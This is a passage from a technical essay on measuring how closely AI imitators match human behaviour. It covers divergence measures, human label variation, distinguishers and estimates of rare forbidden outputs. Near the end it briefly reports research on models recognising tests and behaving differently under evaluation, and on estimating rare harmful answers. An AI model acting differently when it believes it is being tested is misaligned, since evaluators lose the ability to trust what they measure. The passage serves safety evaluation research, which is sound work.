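| Temperature 1.3 | 14,476 | 15,265 |
| Top-p, threshold 0.9 | 10.4 | 69.8 |
| Top-p, threshold 0.95 | 19.1 | 83.7 |

The unmodified model was less predictable than people, while a temperature of 0.7 made it far more predictable and repetitive. The perplexities are noisy. Raising k from 50 to 75 lowered perplexity from 16.0 to 9.6, although allowing more tokens should raise it. Top-p at 0.95 came fairly close to people on both measures, but many very different distributions have the same two averages.

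Meister and colleagues measured the trade-off between the two kinds of failure, using a larger model, GPT-J, in place of the unknown human probabilities. As they adjusted smaller models more strongly, the reverse cross-entropy generally fell and the forward cross-entropy, smoothed to keep it finite, rose. The reverse KL divergence generally rose too, because the models' entropy fell even more than the reverse cross-entropy did. MAUVE scores were highest at intermediate settings.

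Some recent models may not need truncation. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) reports that, for models whose accuracy holds up at high temperatures, no truncation method beat plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0 on two sets of test questions. A developer could sample from such a model without truncation, which would keep the forward divergence finite, but correct answers to test questions are not evidence of human-like writing.

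### Scores that combine both views

Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a score called HUSE that detects both failures. It approximates the best possible classifier, which compares a text's probabilities under P and Q. In place of P, they used the average rating from 20 online workers, who scored how typical each sentence was from 1 to 5. On sentences from Reddit, this average had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of the sentence's actual frequency. A simple classifier then uses the average rating and the model's probability to predict whether a human or the model wrote each sentence, and HUSE is twice its error rate. With the best possible classifier, HUSE would be 1 minus the total variation distance between P and Q.

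For news headlines, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 raised the score based on ratings alone from 0.58 to 0.92, so the headlines looked much more human. But HUSE fell from 0.53 to 0.26, because the model's probabilities revealed the lack of variety. Each score rests on only 100 human and 100 machine sentences, but the drop is far larger than sampling error would explain. Like other classifier tests, HUSE can show that a model is bad but not that it is good.

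Researchers working on image models instead measured the two failures separately. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) argued that no single number can distinguish them. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) adopted a simpler definition, in which *precision* is the share of the model's output that is realistic and *recall* is the share of real data that the model could produce. The noisy mixture has a precision of about 1 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, while the lookup table has perfect precision and almost no recall.

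If any output with a nonzero probability under P counts as realistic, then 1 minus the precision is the probability that the imitator does something the demonstrator never would. The target limits this probability to one in a million. In practice, evaluators count an output as realistic if its embedding is close enough to a real example's, so they would accept a letter with the wrong account number.

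The 2018 definition compares probabilities instead of checking only whether they are zero. For each positive number λ, it calculates a precision of Σ min(λP(x), Q(x)) and a recall equal to that precision divided by λ. At λ = 1, both equal 1 minus the total variation distance, as does an ideal HUSE score. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) showed that these values are weighted sums of the best possible classifier's two error rates. An imperfect classifier makes more errors, so using one overestimates both precision and recall. Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024) brought most of the competing versions into this framework in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models*.

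*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) measured the precision and recall of language models. Lowering the temperature usually raised precision and reduced recall, but raising the temperature did little for recall and eventually made recall worse. People use only a small part of the vocabulary in most contexts, so a higher temperature mostly adds words that don't fit.

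They also trained a one-billion-parameter model, Olmo-1B, to write stories. Ordinary training gave a precision of 81.4 per cent and a recall of 8.9 per cent. A method that gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability raised precision to 99.3 per cent but lowered recall to 0.2 per cent. Even at that precision, 7 stories in 1,000 would count as unrealistic, which is 7,000 times the one-in-a-million limit.

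## Measuring human variation with repeated answers

Most of the difficulties so far arise because a record holds only one human answer to each input. An evaluator who can choose the input can instead ask many people the same question and count their answers. The counts give a direct estimate of the demonstrator's probabilities, which the evaluator can use to calculate the entropy and the divergence of any imitator whose probabilities are available.

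Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 answers per question from online workers. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, covers 3,113 questions from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, where workers read a short context and chose whether a statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. It also covers 1,532 questions from a third, αNLI, where workers chose the likelier of two explanations for an event.

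From SNLI and MNLI, the researchers took only questions on which three of the five original workers had agreed. The majority answer changed for 25 per cent of the SNLI questions and 32 per cent of the MNLI questions. For example, one context describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the original workers called this correct, but 93 of the 100 new workers chose "neither". On other questions, people were almost evenly divided. They split 50 to 50 over whether someone gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

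### Variation or error

Developers have usually treated such disagreement as noise and kept the majority's answer. Plank (2022) argues against this in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. Plank uses *human label variation* for plausible differences between answers, which arise because a question is ambiguous, several answers are correct, or people are unsure or hold different views. Plank counts slips of attention as errors, but describes separating errors from variation as an open problem.

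Some of the apparent variation comes from annotators' mistakes. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 of the MNLI questions in ChaosNLI and explained each choice, then judged whether their own and each other's labels were valid. After they rejected the invalid labels, far fewer questions had more than one label.

Nie and colleagues tried to screen out careless workers for the SNLI and MNLI questions with an entry test of five easy questions, which 40 per cent of applicants failed. They also blocked 14 per cent of workers for poor accuracy on easy questions. The remaining workers still gave the accepted answer to easy questions only about 92 per cent of the time. If the other 8 per cent are mistakes split evenly between the two wrong labels, a question that all attentive people answer alike has a measured entropy of 0.33 nats.

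Working conditions also affect how much annotators agree. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all the annotators labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.33 lower for those labelled more than a day apart. The paper links the delays to academic pressure on the annotators, so the passage of time may not have caused the lower agreement.

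An evaluator of the refund imitator should keep the slips that employees make at work, because those are part of P, unlike the slips of bored online workers. If the online workers' slips raise the estimated entropy, and the evaluator subtracts that estimate from a loss measured on the employees, the imitator will look closer to the employees than it is.

### How far a hundred answers are from the truth

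Suppose n people each choose one of k answers, and let P̂(x) be the share who choose x. When n is large,

KL(P̂||P) ≈ ½ Σ (P̂(x) − P(x))² / P(x).

The average of (P̂(x) − P(x))² is the variance of the share, P(x)(1 − P(x))/n. Substituting this gives Σ (1 − P(x)) / 2n, so the average divergence of the observed shares from the true probabilities is about

(k − 1) / 2n.

For three labels and 100 people, this is 0.01 nats. Reducing it to 10^-6 nats, the target for a whole episode, takes a million answers to one question. Nie and colleagues paid up to five cents an answer, so a million answers could cost $50,000.

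The same formula appeared earlier as the bias of an entropy calculated from observed frequencies, called the *plug-in entropy*. The two quantities agree because, for any set of answers,

−Σ P̂(x) ln P(x) = H(P̂) + KL(P̂||P).

Over many repetitions of the survey, P̂ averages to P, so the left-hand side averages to H(P). The plug-in entropy is therefore too low on average by exactly the average of KL(P̂||P). Replacing P with Q in the logarithm shows that the measured divergence KL(P̂||Q) is too high by the same amount. With 100 answers per question, a perfect imitator would appear to be 0.01 nats from the demonstrator.

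This bias is conservative because it makes the imitator look worse. The evaluator also knows there are only three possible labels, so the theorem on entropy lower bounds is no obstacle here.

Asking more questions does not remove the bias. For someone with the refund employee's probabilities, the entropy estimate from 100 answers has a standard deviation of about 0.07 nats, seven times the bias. Averaging over 1,599 questions, the number from MNLI, reduces the standard deviation to about 0.002 nats, but the bias is still 0.01. The evaluator can add (k − 1)/2n to the estimate, but this corrects only the leading term of the bias. The next term is about 0.00013 nats in this example, 130 times the target, and it depends on the unknown probabilities.

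### Human agreement as a noise ceiling

Even a perfect imitator would not match a panel's answers exactly, so researchers often compare a model with a second human panel. The agreement between the two panels is the *noise ceiling*. Nie and colleagues recruited new workers to give another 100 labels to each of 200 questions from each part of ChaosNLI. The table shows forward divergences in nats per question. The chance figures are twice (k − 1)/2n because both panels have sampling noise.

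| Comparison with the first panel | SNLI | MNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second panel, expected from chance alone | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Second panel, measured | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| Best of nine models from 2020 or earlier | 0.468 | 0.665 | 0.827 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.546 | 0.356 | 0.406 |

On MNLI and αNLI, every model did worse than giving all the answers equal probability. The models, trained on single labels, were too confident when people disagreed. Models with higher accuracy on the majority label did not consistently have lower divergence.

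The last row also gives the human entropy, because the divergence from P to an even guess among three labels is ln 3 − H(P). The average plug-in entropy is 0.74 nats on MNLI and 0.55 on SNLI. These are direct estimates of the human entropy, which nobody can measure for conversations.

The two panels differed by more than the formula predicts. The formula's approximation is poor for rare labels, and a label that only the first panel uses makes the divergence infinite unless someone adjusts the counts. There may also have been a real difference between the two groups of workers, in which case no imitator could match both.

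A model can reach the noise ceiling without being a perfect imitator. If the panels differ only by chance, the second panel is 0.02 nats from the first on average, while a perfect imitator would be 0.01 nats away. A model that is also 0.02 nats from the first panel therefore has a true divergence of about 0.01 nats per question, ten thousand times the target.

### Recent results on labels

Few datasets have as many answers per item as ChaosNLI. Most language benchmarks collect three to five labels per item, according to *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026). For images, *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 labels for each test picture in a standard ten-category collection. Ordinary classifiers did not match people's uncertainty about the pictures,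 but classifiers trained on the human label distributions did. If all ten categories were plausible for a picture, the label shares estimated from 50 labels would be about 0.09 nats from the true shares.

Small panels make it hard to judge the best current systems. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Learning with Disagreements competition, in which 15 teams predicted how people's answers would divide. One task was to predict what share of annotators would find a social-media reply ironic. The organisers measured error by adding up the absolute differences between the predicted and recorded shares for "ironic" and "not ironic". The best system's average error was 0.422, compared with 0.518 for always predicting the most frequent distribution.

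But each reply had only about five labels. If the true probability of an "ironic" label is 30 per cent, the shares recorded from five people differ from the true probabilities by an average of 0.35 on the same measure. Much of the winning system's 0.422 may therefore come from noise in the human labels.

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) put 1,000 questions from each of ChaosNLI's three parts to a panel of 32 language models. They measured the panel's error as the sum of squared differences between the share of models and the share of humans choosing each answer. For a panel of m randomly chosen people, this error is proportional to 1/m. The 32 models did only as well as 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on αNLI. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, because the models share many errors. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models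 gives 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people.

This squared error is MMD² with a kernel that counts only exact matches, so it is a lower bound on the KL divergence in either direction. On MNLI the squared error averaged 0.197, so even after allowing for noise in the human labels, the KL divergence between the panel and people was at least 0.19 nats per question. Li and colleagues used each model's single answer at temperature zero, so the models' full probabilities could be closer to the human shares.

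Larger models do not reliably match human answers more closely. In content moderation, *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that larger language models were more confident than smaller ones and diverged more from human annotations.

### Next words

An imitator of human writing chooses among thousands of words instead of three labels. In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) used the Provo corpus, in which about 40 people guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points in 55 short English passages. They split the people at each point in half and found an average total variation distance of 0.42 between the two halves' guesses.

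That figure may be mostly noise. If ten words were equally likely, two groups of 20 people would differ by about 0.37 by chance alone. The tested models were further away, at 0.64 for GPT-2, 0.61 for the much larger BLOOM and 0.76 for the 2022 version of ChatGPT. Sampling noise cannot explain those larger distances, because the model comparisons used more answers than the comparison between two halves of the human answers.

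A common calibration test missed the problem. It treats the word in the original passage as the correct answer and checks whether words a model predicts with, say, 60 per cent confidence are correct 60 per cent of the time. GPT-2's average error on this test was 0.02, while one half of the human answers had an error of 0.11, so with only one recorded word at each point, GPT-2 would have looked better calibrated than people.

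Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, tested Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 3,085 unfinished sentences, each with at least 100 human answers. Words that three out of four people gave had an average probability of about 0.25 under the best-fitting model. Grouping the answers into that word and everything else gives a divergence of at least 0.55 nats at such points. Larger models ranked the human answers more accurately. Pythia learned from web pages, books and other text rather than from people completing sentences in an experiment, so some of the gap may reflect a difference between the two kinds of demonstrator.

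A hundred answers also reveal little about rare words, even though a safety guarantee depends on them. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) calls this limitation low resolution. If one person in a thousand would give a certain word, it has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 100. When it does appear, its recorded share is at least 1 per cent, which is at least ten times its true share.

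### Whole replies

Repeated answers are much less informative for longer texts, because the number of possible wordings multiplies with every word. For a 10-token reply with 72 billion possible wordings, reducing the error to 0.01 nats would take about 3.6 trillion replies to one prompt, according to the formula (k − 1)/2n.

In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) compared how much human and machine texts vary, without estimating the texts' probabilities. They used collections with at least five human texts per input, covering translation, simplification, storytelling and conversation. For each input, they measured how much pairs of human texts differed in vocabulary, grammar and meaning, and did the same for pairs of machine texts. The machine texts varied less than the human texts in translation and simplification, and more in stories and conversation. In one example,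 ten people translated "reacted cautiously" into German in six different ways, while all ten machine translations used the same phrase.

Under most sampling settings, the models did not differ from people much more than two groups of people differed from each other. But texts can vary by the right amount and still be wrong. One model fit well on these measures but answered a marriage proposal with a remark about "the strength or weakness of the plot".

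The instructions to the writers also affected the human variation. In the conversation data, annotators wrote up to three alternative replies each and had to avoid short, generic ones such as "Sure". An imitator that matched these replies would be matching people who were trying to vary their replies.

The chain rule lets an evaluator measure divergence one word at a time, so the options at each point are the plausible next words rather than all the plausible conversations. The evaluator can pick random points in recorded conversations, ask many people for the next word at each, and average the divergences. With ten plausible words and 40 people at each point, the bias is still about 0.11 nats per token, or more than 1,000 nats per episode. Reducing it to 10^-10 nats per token without a correction would take 45 billion people at every point, more than five times the world's population.

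### A population or one person

Asking many people once measures a population, which can behave very differently from any of its members. Suppose half the refund staff always grant refunds and the other half always refuse. Surveying the staff gives an entropy of ln 2, although each employee is predictable. An imitator that tosses a fair coin for every request matches the survey exactly. But if one employee handles all ten requests in an episode, the result is always ten grants or ten refusals, while the imitator nearly always produces a mixture. Its divergence from the staff over the episode is 9 ln 2, or 6.2 nats.

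The same problem affects surveys that ask people to continue someone else's conversation. Suppose half the staff grant 95 per cent of refund requests and the other half grant 45 per cent. An employee who has just granted one is probably from the generous half, and has a 79 per cent chance of granting the next. If the evaluator shows the conversation to randomly chosen staff and asks what they would do next, only 70 per cent will grant the request. The survey's figure is too low because it weights all employees equally, while P(next step | history) gives more weight to those who were more likely to produce the history. The error is 0.02 nats for a single decision.

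If the demonstrator is one person, the evaluator would have to ask that person repeatedly. People tend to be more consistent with themselves than with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of texts on a five-point scale, and rated some pairs again after a long delay. No second rating differed from the first by more than one point, but agreement between annotators on overall similarity was only 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement.

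Repeating a question can change the answers. Someone who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it, which makes the entropy estimate too low. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that retesting can also increase carelessness, distraction and the tendency to relax standards when tired. The median time per answer for MNLI questions in ChaosNLI was 13 seconds. At that rate, one person would need nearly two years of full-time work to answer a single question a million times.

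Another approach is to learn each person's habits from their answers to different questions. The three best systems in the 2025 competition first predicted individual annotators, then combined the predictions into a distribution. When four annotators rated whether pairs of questions had the same meaning, the best system's average error was 8 per cent of the scale, compared with 36 per cent for always predicting the most frequent label. Predicting individuals was much harder on the irony task, which had 506 annotators. The best system was wrong 28.9 per cent of the time, compared with 31.6 per cent for always predicting the most frequent label. All the test annotators also appeared in the training data, so these results do not show how well the systems would predict a new person.

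### Openings in chess

Some situations recur naturally. Every standard game of chess starts from the same position, in which White has 20 legal moves. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a network that learned to predict human moves from 169 million games on the website Lichess. If those games were independent, the recorded frequencies of the first move would differ from the players' true probabilities by about 19/(2 × 169,000,000), or 5.6 × 10^-8 nats. An evaluator could therefore measure human behaviour in this one decision more precisely than the target of 10^-6 nats requires.

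The games are not independent, because the same people play many of them and have favourite openings. If each person played 100 games and always opened the same way, there would be only 1.69 million independent choices, and the error would be 5.6 × 10^-6 nats. Separating players by skill would leave even fewer independent choices in each group.

The precision also falls quickly as the game goes on. In a position with 30 legal moves, reducing the error to 10^-6 nats requires 14.5 million games, so about one game in twelve would have to reach that position. Only a few of the earliest positions could be that common. Reducing the error to 0.01 nats requires only 1,450 games, so chess records could provide distributions as precise as ChaosNLI's for many more positions.

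Researchers usually leave these positions out of their tests. *Chessformer* (2026) used a standard test set that omits the first ten moves of each game because networks can easily memorise them. *UniMaia* (2026) confirms that omitting them is common, but keeps the opening moves in some of its own tests.

The usual scores do not measure closeness to the human distribution either. One is how often the network's most likely move is the one the person played. Another is the average probability the network gives to the person's move. For the refund employee, an exact copy and an imitator that always grants refunds both get 70 per cent on the first score. On the second, the exact copy gets 0.54 and the other gets 0.70, although it is the worse imitator.

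Comparing a network's probabilities with the recorded opening frequencies would avoid this problem. But a network can match those frequencies by memorising them, so even a very close match would be weak evidence of how it behaves in positions nobody has played.

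## Guarantees against limited observers and for named events

An evaluator can use repeated answers to find the entropy of a single human decision but not of a whole conversation, and so may have to settle for a weaker claim than that the KL divergence is small. The evaluator could still try to show, without knowing the human entropy, that no observer with limited resources can tell the imitator from the demonstrator, or that the imitator will hardly ever do one particular thing, such as sending a refund to the wrong account.

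### Distinguishers with a short window

Cao and Vempala consider an observer who reads the start of a human text and the next k tokens, which come from either the same writer or the model. A *next-k-token distinguisher* is a rule that outputs 0 or 1 given the earlier text and the k new tokens. Its *advantage* is how much more often it outputs 1 for the model's tokens than for the human's, averaged over all positions in human texts. For example, a distinguisher could output 1 whenever a refund letter gives a different account number from the one earlier in the conversation. If it outputs 1 for 3 per cent of the imitator's k-token continuations and 1 per cent of the employee's, its advantage is 0.02.

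A small divergence limits the advantage of every such distinguisher. From Pinsker's inequality, Cao and Vempala derive that the advantage is at most √(k × KL / 2n) for windows of k tokens in texts of n tokens. At the target of 10^-6 nats, with windows of 100 tokens in episodes of 10,000, no distinguisher can have an advantage above about 0.00007. Their main theorem limits the advantage without using the value of the divergence.

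The proof starts by using a distinguisher to improve the model. If the distinguisher has advantage a, we multiply the model's probability for each k-token continuation by e^(−a) when the distinguisher outputs 1, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. In the refund example, each of the employee's replies counts as one token, and the distinguisher outputs 1 for anything except a grant. The imitator's probability of such a reply is 0.40 and the employee's is 0.30, so a is 0.10. The adjustment changes the imitator's probabilities for the three replies from 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 to 0.624, 0.235 and 0.141, which lowers its loss by 0.0088 nats.

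To see how much the loss falls in general, let q be the probability that the distinguisher outputs 1 on the model's text, and p the probability that it does so on human text. On human text, the multiplication raises the average loss by ap per window, and the rescaling lowers it by −ln[1 − q(1 − e^(−a))], which is at least aq − a²/2. Since q − p averages a, the net reduction is at least a²/2 per window. A text of n tokens has about n/k non-overlapping windows, so the reduction is at least about a²/(2k) per token. Cao and Vempala guarantee half of this, a²/(4k).

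The theorem is the contrapositive of this argument. If no slightly larger network could lower the loss by a²/4k, then no distinguisher of bounded size has advantage a, because building one into the network would lower the loss by that much. Applying the theorem doesn't require finding a distinguisher, and the entropy cancels, as in any comparison of two losses.

With k = 100 and a = 0.01, the threshold is 2.5 × 10^-7 nats per token, 2,500 times the target's allowance. The uncertainty in the precise comparison of two OLMo2 versions was about 180 times this threshold, so reducing it to the threshold would take about 31,000 times as much text.

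Most network sizes are large enough to pass. A network that gives 50,000 tokens equal probability has a loss of 10.8 nats per token, and the loss cannot go below zero, so as the size increases step by step, the loss can fall by more than the threshold at most 43 million times. Cao and Vempala choose a size at random from a range about ten times as long, so there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the next size up does not lower the loss by more than the threshold.

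### Applying the theorem to a real network

The guarantee depends on the lowest loss that any network of the larger size could reach, but training gives the loss of only one such network. If the larger network improves on the smaller one by less than 2.5 × 10^-7 nats, training may have missed better weights. Cao and Vempala also assume that training minimises the loss on the demonstrator's true distribution, and they leave open how much recorded text would be enough.

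The larger network must also have time to make the adjustment. Rescaling means summing over every possible continuation, and with 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 continuations of length 100. The theorem therefore allows running times that grow exponentially with k. Ignoring constant factors and vocabulary size, a guarantee against distinguishers with a million nodes could require a network with 10^18 nodes and a running-time multiplier of one followed by 32 million zeros. Two ordinary networks of slightly different sizes do not satisfy this condition, no matter how close their losses are.

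Some of this extra computation seems unavoidable. A small program can check whether someone has factored a large number correctly, so an imitator of texts containing such factorisations has to be able to factor. Cao and Vempala prove their theorem only for recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one token to the next, and not for transformers. Their adjustment lowers the loss of any model, but their bound on network size applies only to recurrent ones.

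Even if every condition held, an advantage of 0.01 would allow the imitator to do something forbidden in one window in a hundred. An episode has 100 such windows, so at that rate it has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one forbidden act. The definition also has the model write only k tokens after each human text, so it does not directly cover the drift that can occur when a model continues from its own output.

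Limiting forbidden acts to one episode in a million would require an advantage of at most 10^-8 per window, for which the threshold is 2.5 × 10^-19 nats per token, 400 million times smaller than the KL target. The general formula is stricter than necessary here, because if the employee never does the act, the adjustment can ban it completely instead of making it slightly rarer. Banning it lowers the loss by about 10^-8 nats per window, or 10^-10 per token, which equals the KL target.

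### Testing particular distinguishers

An evaluator who lists the distinguishers in advance can avoid the theorem's assumptions. For each of many human histories, the evaluator takes the employee's actual continuation and one by the imitator, then runs every distinguisher on both. About 380,000 independent histories are enough to measure the advantages of a million distinguishers, with 99 per cent confidence that every measurement is within 0.01 of the true value. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities is likely to be from its true value.

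The number of histories needed does not depend on the length or entropy of the conversations, and it grows only with the logarithm of the number of distinguishers. About 14 million histories would be enough to test every program of up to 1,000 bits, but nobody could run all 10^301 of those programs.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studies the same kind of guarantee for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient survives for five years. A predictor gives each case a probability. It is *outcome indistinguishable* to a set of distinguishers if replacing the real outcomes with random ones drawn from its probabilities changes each distinguisher's chance of outputting 1 by at most ε.

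This definition does not require the demonstrator to be truly random. If the employee grants half of all refunds by a rule that no distinguisher in the set can detect, an imitator that tosses a fair coin is outcome indistinguishable from the employee, despite its large divergence. The guarantee therefore protects the company only against harm that those distinguishers could detect. If the employee used the rule to reject fraudulent claims, the imitator will pay half of those claims.

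Dwork and colleagues define four versions of the guarantee, which differ in what the distinguishers can see:

- the case and its outcome;
- the prediction for that case as well;
- the predictions for any other cases they ask about;
- the predictor's full code.

When distinguishers see only the prediction for the case at hand, the guarantee is closely related to *multicalibration*, which requires predictions to be calibrated within each of many groups of cases as well as overall. In this setting, a predictor of size about s/ε² is enough for distinguishers of size s, however complicated the process that produces the real outcomes. With ε = 0.01, the predictor is about 10,000 times as large as the distinguishers, ignoring constant factors.

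The guarantee requires a much larger predictor when distinguishers have more access. If they can ask for q predictions, the predictor's size in Dwork and colleagues' construction grows as q to a power of order 1/ε². For q = 2 and ε = 0.01, this factor is about 10^3010. Dwork and colleagues also prove, under plausible assumptions about hard computational problems, that the required size cannot in general be polynomial in s and 1/ε. Evaluators who can query a network or read its weights have this kind of access.

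### Counting a named event

An evaluator can put an upper bound on the probability of a specific act using only the imitator's output. If the act has probability q per episode, it is absent from n independent episodes with probability (1 − q)^n. This is below 5 per cent when q is more than about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. After n episodes without the act, the evaluator can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that q is at most 3/n. For example, three million such episodes give a bound of one in a million.

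A list of a thousand forbidden acts can count as one event, so covering the whole list takes no more episodes than covering a single act. The event can also be "anything an experienced supervisor would call unacceptable", which includes some acts that nobody thought of beforehand.

Three million episodes of 10,000 tokens contain 30 billion tokens, so a program would have to do most of the reading. If it misses a fifth of the forbidden acts, the limit rises to 1.25 in a million. If it flags one harmless episode in 10,000, people have to read about 300 harmless episodes. A good imitator can also fail by bad luck, since one that does something forbidden in one episode in ten million has a 26 per cent chance of doing so at least once in three million episodes.

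### Estimating rarer events

A limit of one in a million may not be enough for a widely used system. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure in one message in a million would happen about 2,500 times a day.

*Importance sampling* can estimate much smaller probabilities. Suppose the imitator does something forbidden in one episode in a million, and a modified copy does it in half of its episodes. The evaluator samples episodes from the copy and weights each one by its probability under the imitator divided by its probability under the copy. If the copy makes every version of the act more likely by the same factor, each occurrence has a weight of 2 × 10^-6. A thousand episodes then give an estimate with a relative standard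 error of about 3 per cent. Sampling from the imitator itself would take a billion episodes for the same precision.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made such copies by adjusting a model's internal activations. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully, but 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to match its estimates, and could estimate probabilities near 10^-4 from 500 samples.

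Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained the copy to make the event likely while penalising its divergence from the original. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as 10^-9, on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Plain sampling would need about 10^11 outputs to estimate a probability of 10^-9 to within 10 per cent. For events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7 in which a particular token appeared, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. The estimates were still rough, and with 128 samples each on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16.

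Yang and colleagues used a simpler method to get accurate reference values for a single token. At each step of an ordinary output, they recorded the probability the model gave to that token, stopping if it appeared. On average, these probabilities add up to the chance that the token appears in an output. If the imitator had to write one special token to send a payment, an evaluator could use this method to estimate the chance of a payment without ever seeing one.

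Importance sampling can fail without warning when an act can happen in several ways. If half the act's probability comes from a wording that the copy almost never produces, the estimate will usually be half the true value, with a small error bar. Yang and colleagues warn that the usual check on the weights can look good even when the sample has missed whole classes of events. Unlike 3/n, an importance-sampling estimate is therefore not a guaranteed upper limit.

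Liu, Didier and colleagues use no modified copy and instead generate many outputs in parallel. They pause the outputs at intervals, duplicate those that seem likely to produce the event and drop some of the others. Adjusting the weights at each pause keeps the estimate unbiased. For a toxic continuation of a children's story, a million plain samples gave a probability of 1.24 × 10^-5. The best version of the method averaged 1.29 × 10^-5 over 40 runs of 14,336 samples, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.0 × 10^-5, larger than the probability itself. That version was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and some other versions were worse than plain sampling.

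The new method's advantage is that its samples remain useful if the definition of the event changes. When the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold, the event's probability rose from 4.39 × 10^-5 to 2.89 × 10^-4. Reusing samples from two methods aimed at the original event gave estimates about 60 per cent too low, while all but one of the reported versions of the new method were within about 2 per cent.

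### Rare inputs

Many failures depend on what the user writes. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for estimating how often a random input would make a small transformer choose a particular next token. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between 10^-9 and 10^-5, but each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that led to the token, was the most accurate.

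Wu and Hilton also tried a method that needs no example of the event. It splits the network's internal activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part as if the two were independent, so 65,536 inputs yield 4.3 billion artificial cases. The method was less accurate than importance sampling, but one like it could work where search is hopeless. For example, if a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but we can estimate the output's probability by treating hashes as random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also estimates rare events from activations, but it approaches the event through a series of less rare ones. Wu and Hilton's experiments cover only single tokens and inputs whose tokens are independent. They do not cover anything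 like a conversation that ends in a wrongly paid refund.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest inputs in a small test to predict how risky the worst input will be in a much larger set. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests produces a forbidden reply with probability 10^-6, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so with probability 10^-4. Then ln(1/probability) has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 100,000 will produce a forbidden reply with a probability of about 1.7 per cent. The method fits this pattern to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

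Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, and 34 per cent of them were too low. A developer can use such a forecast as a warning of a risk that did not appear in testing, but it is too inaccurate to certify a limit of one in a million.

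### Matching the conditions of use

All these estimates depend on the situations in the test. If no situation is more than W times as common in use as in testing, the 3/n limit becomes 3W/n. But a situation that is very rare in testing can be common in use. Suppose the imitator always pays the wrong account when a customer writes in a certain way, and customers write that way in one test episode in ten million. There is a 74 per cent chance that three million test episodes will not include it. If fraudsters discover the trick and use it in one conversation in a thousand, the imitator will make the wrong payment a thousand times as often as the 3/n limit of one in a million. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless-looking rewordings could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

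A model may also behave differently if it can recognise a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's attempt to test models in conditions like real use. They report that the simulations gave informative estimates of misbehaviour after release, and that models seemed to take the simulations for tests about as often as they took real traffic for tests. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that such simulations lose resolution for events that are rare enough, and that searching for failures does not measure how probable they are.

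The table compares these claims with the KL guarantee.

| Claim | What the evaluator assumes | What the evaluator measures | What follows about unforeseen events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL is at most 10^-6 nats per episode | The human entropy, to about ten decimal places per token | Held-out loss, to the same precision | Anything the demonstrator never does has at most a one-in-a-million chance per episode |
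| No bounded distinguisher has an advantage of 0.01 over 100 tokens | Training finds the lowest possible loss, and the larger network has enough running time | The difference between two networks' losses | Common differences that a bounded distinguisher could detect are ruled out, but rare acts are not |
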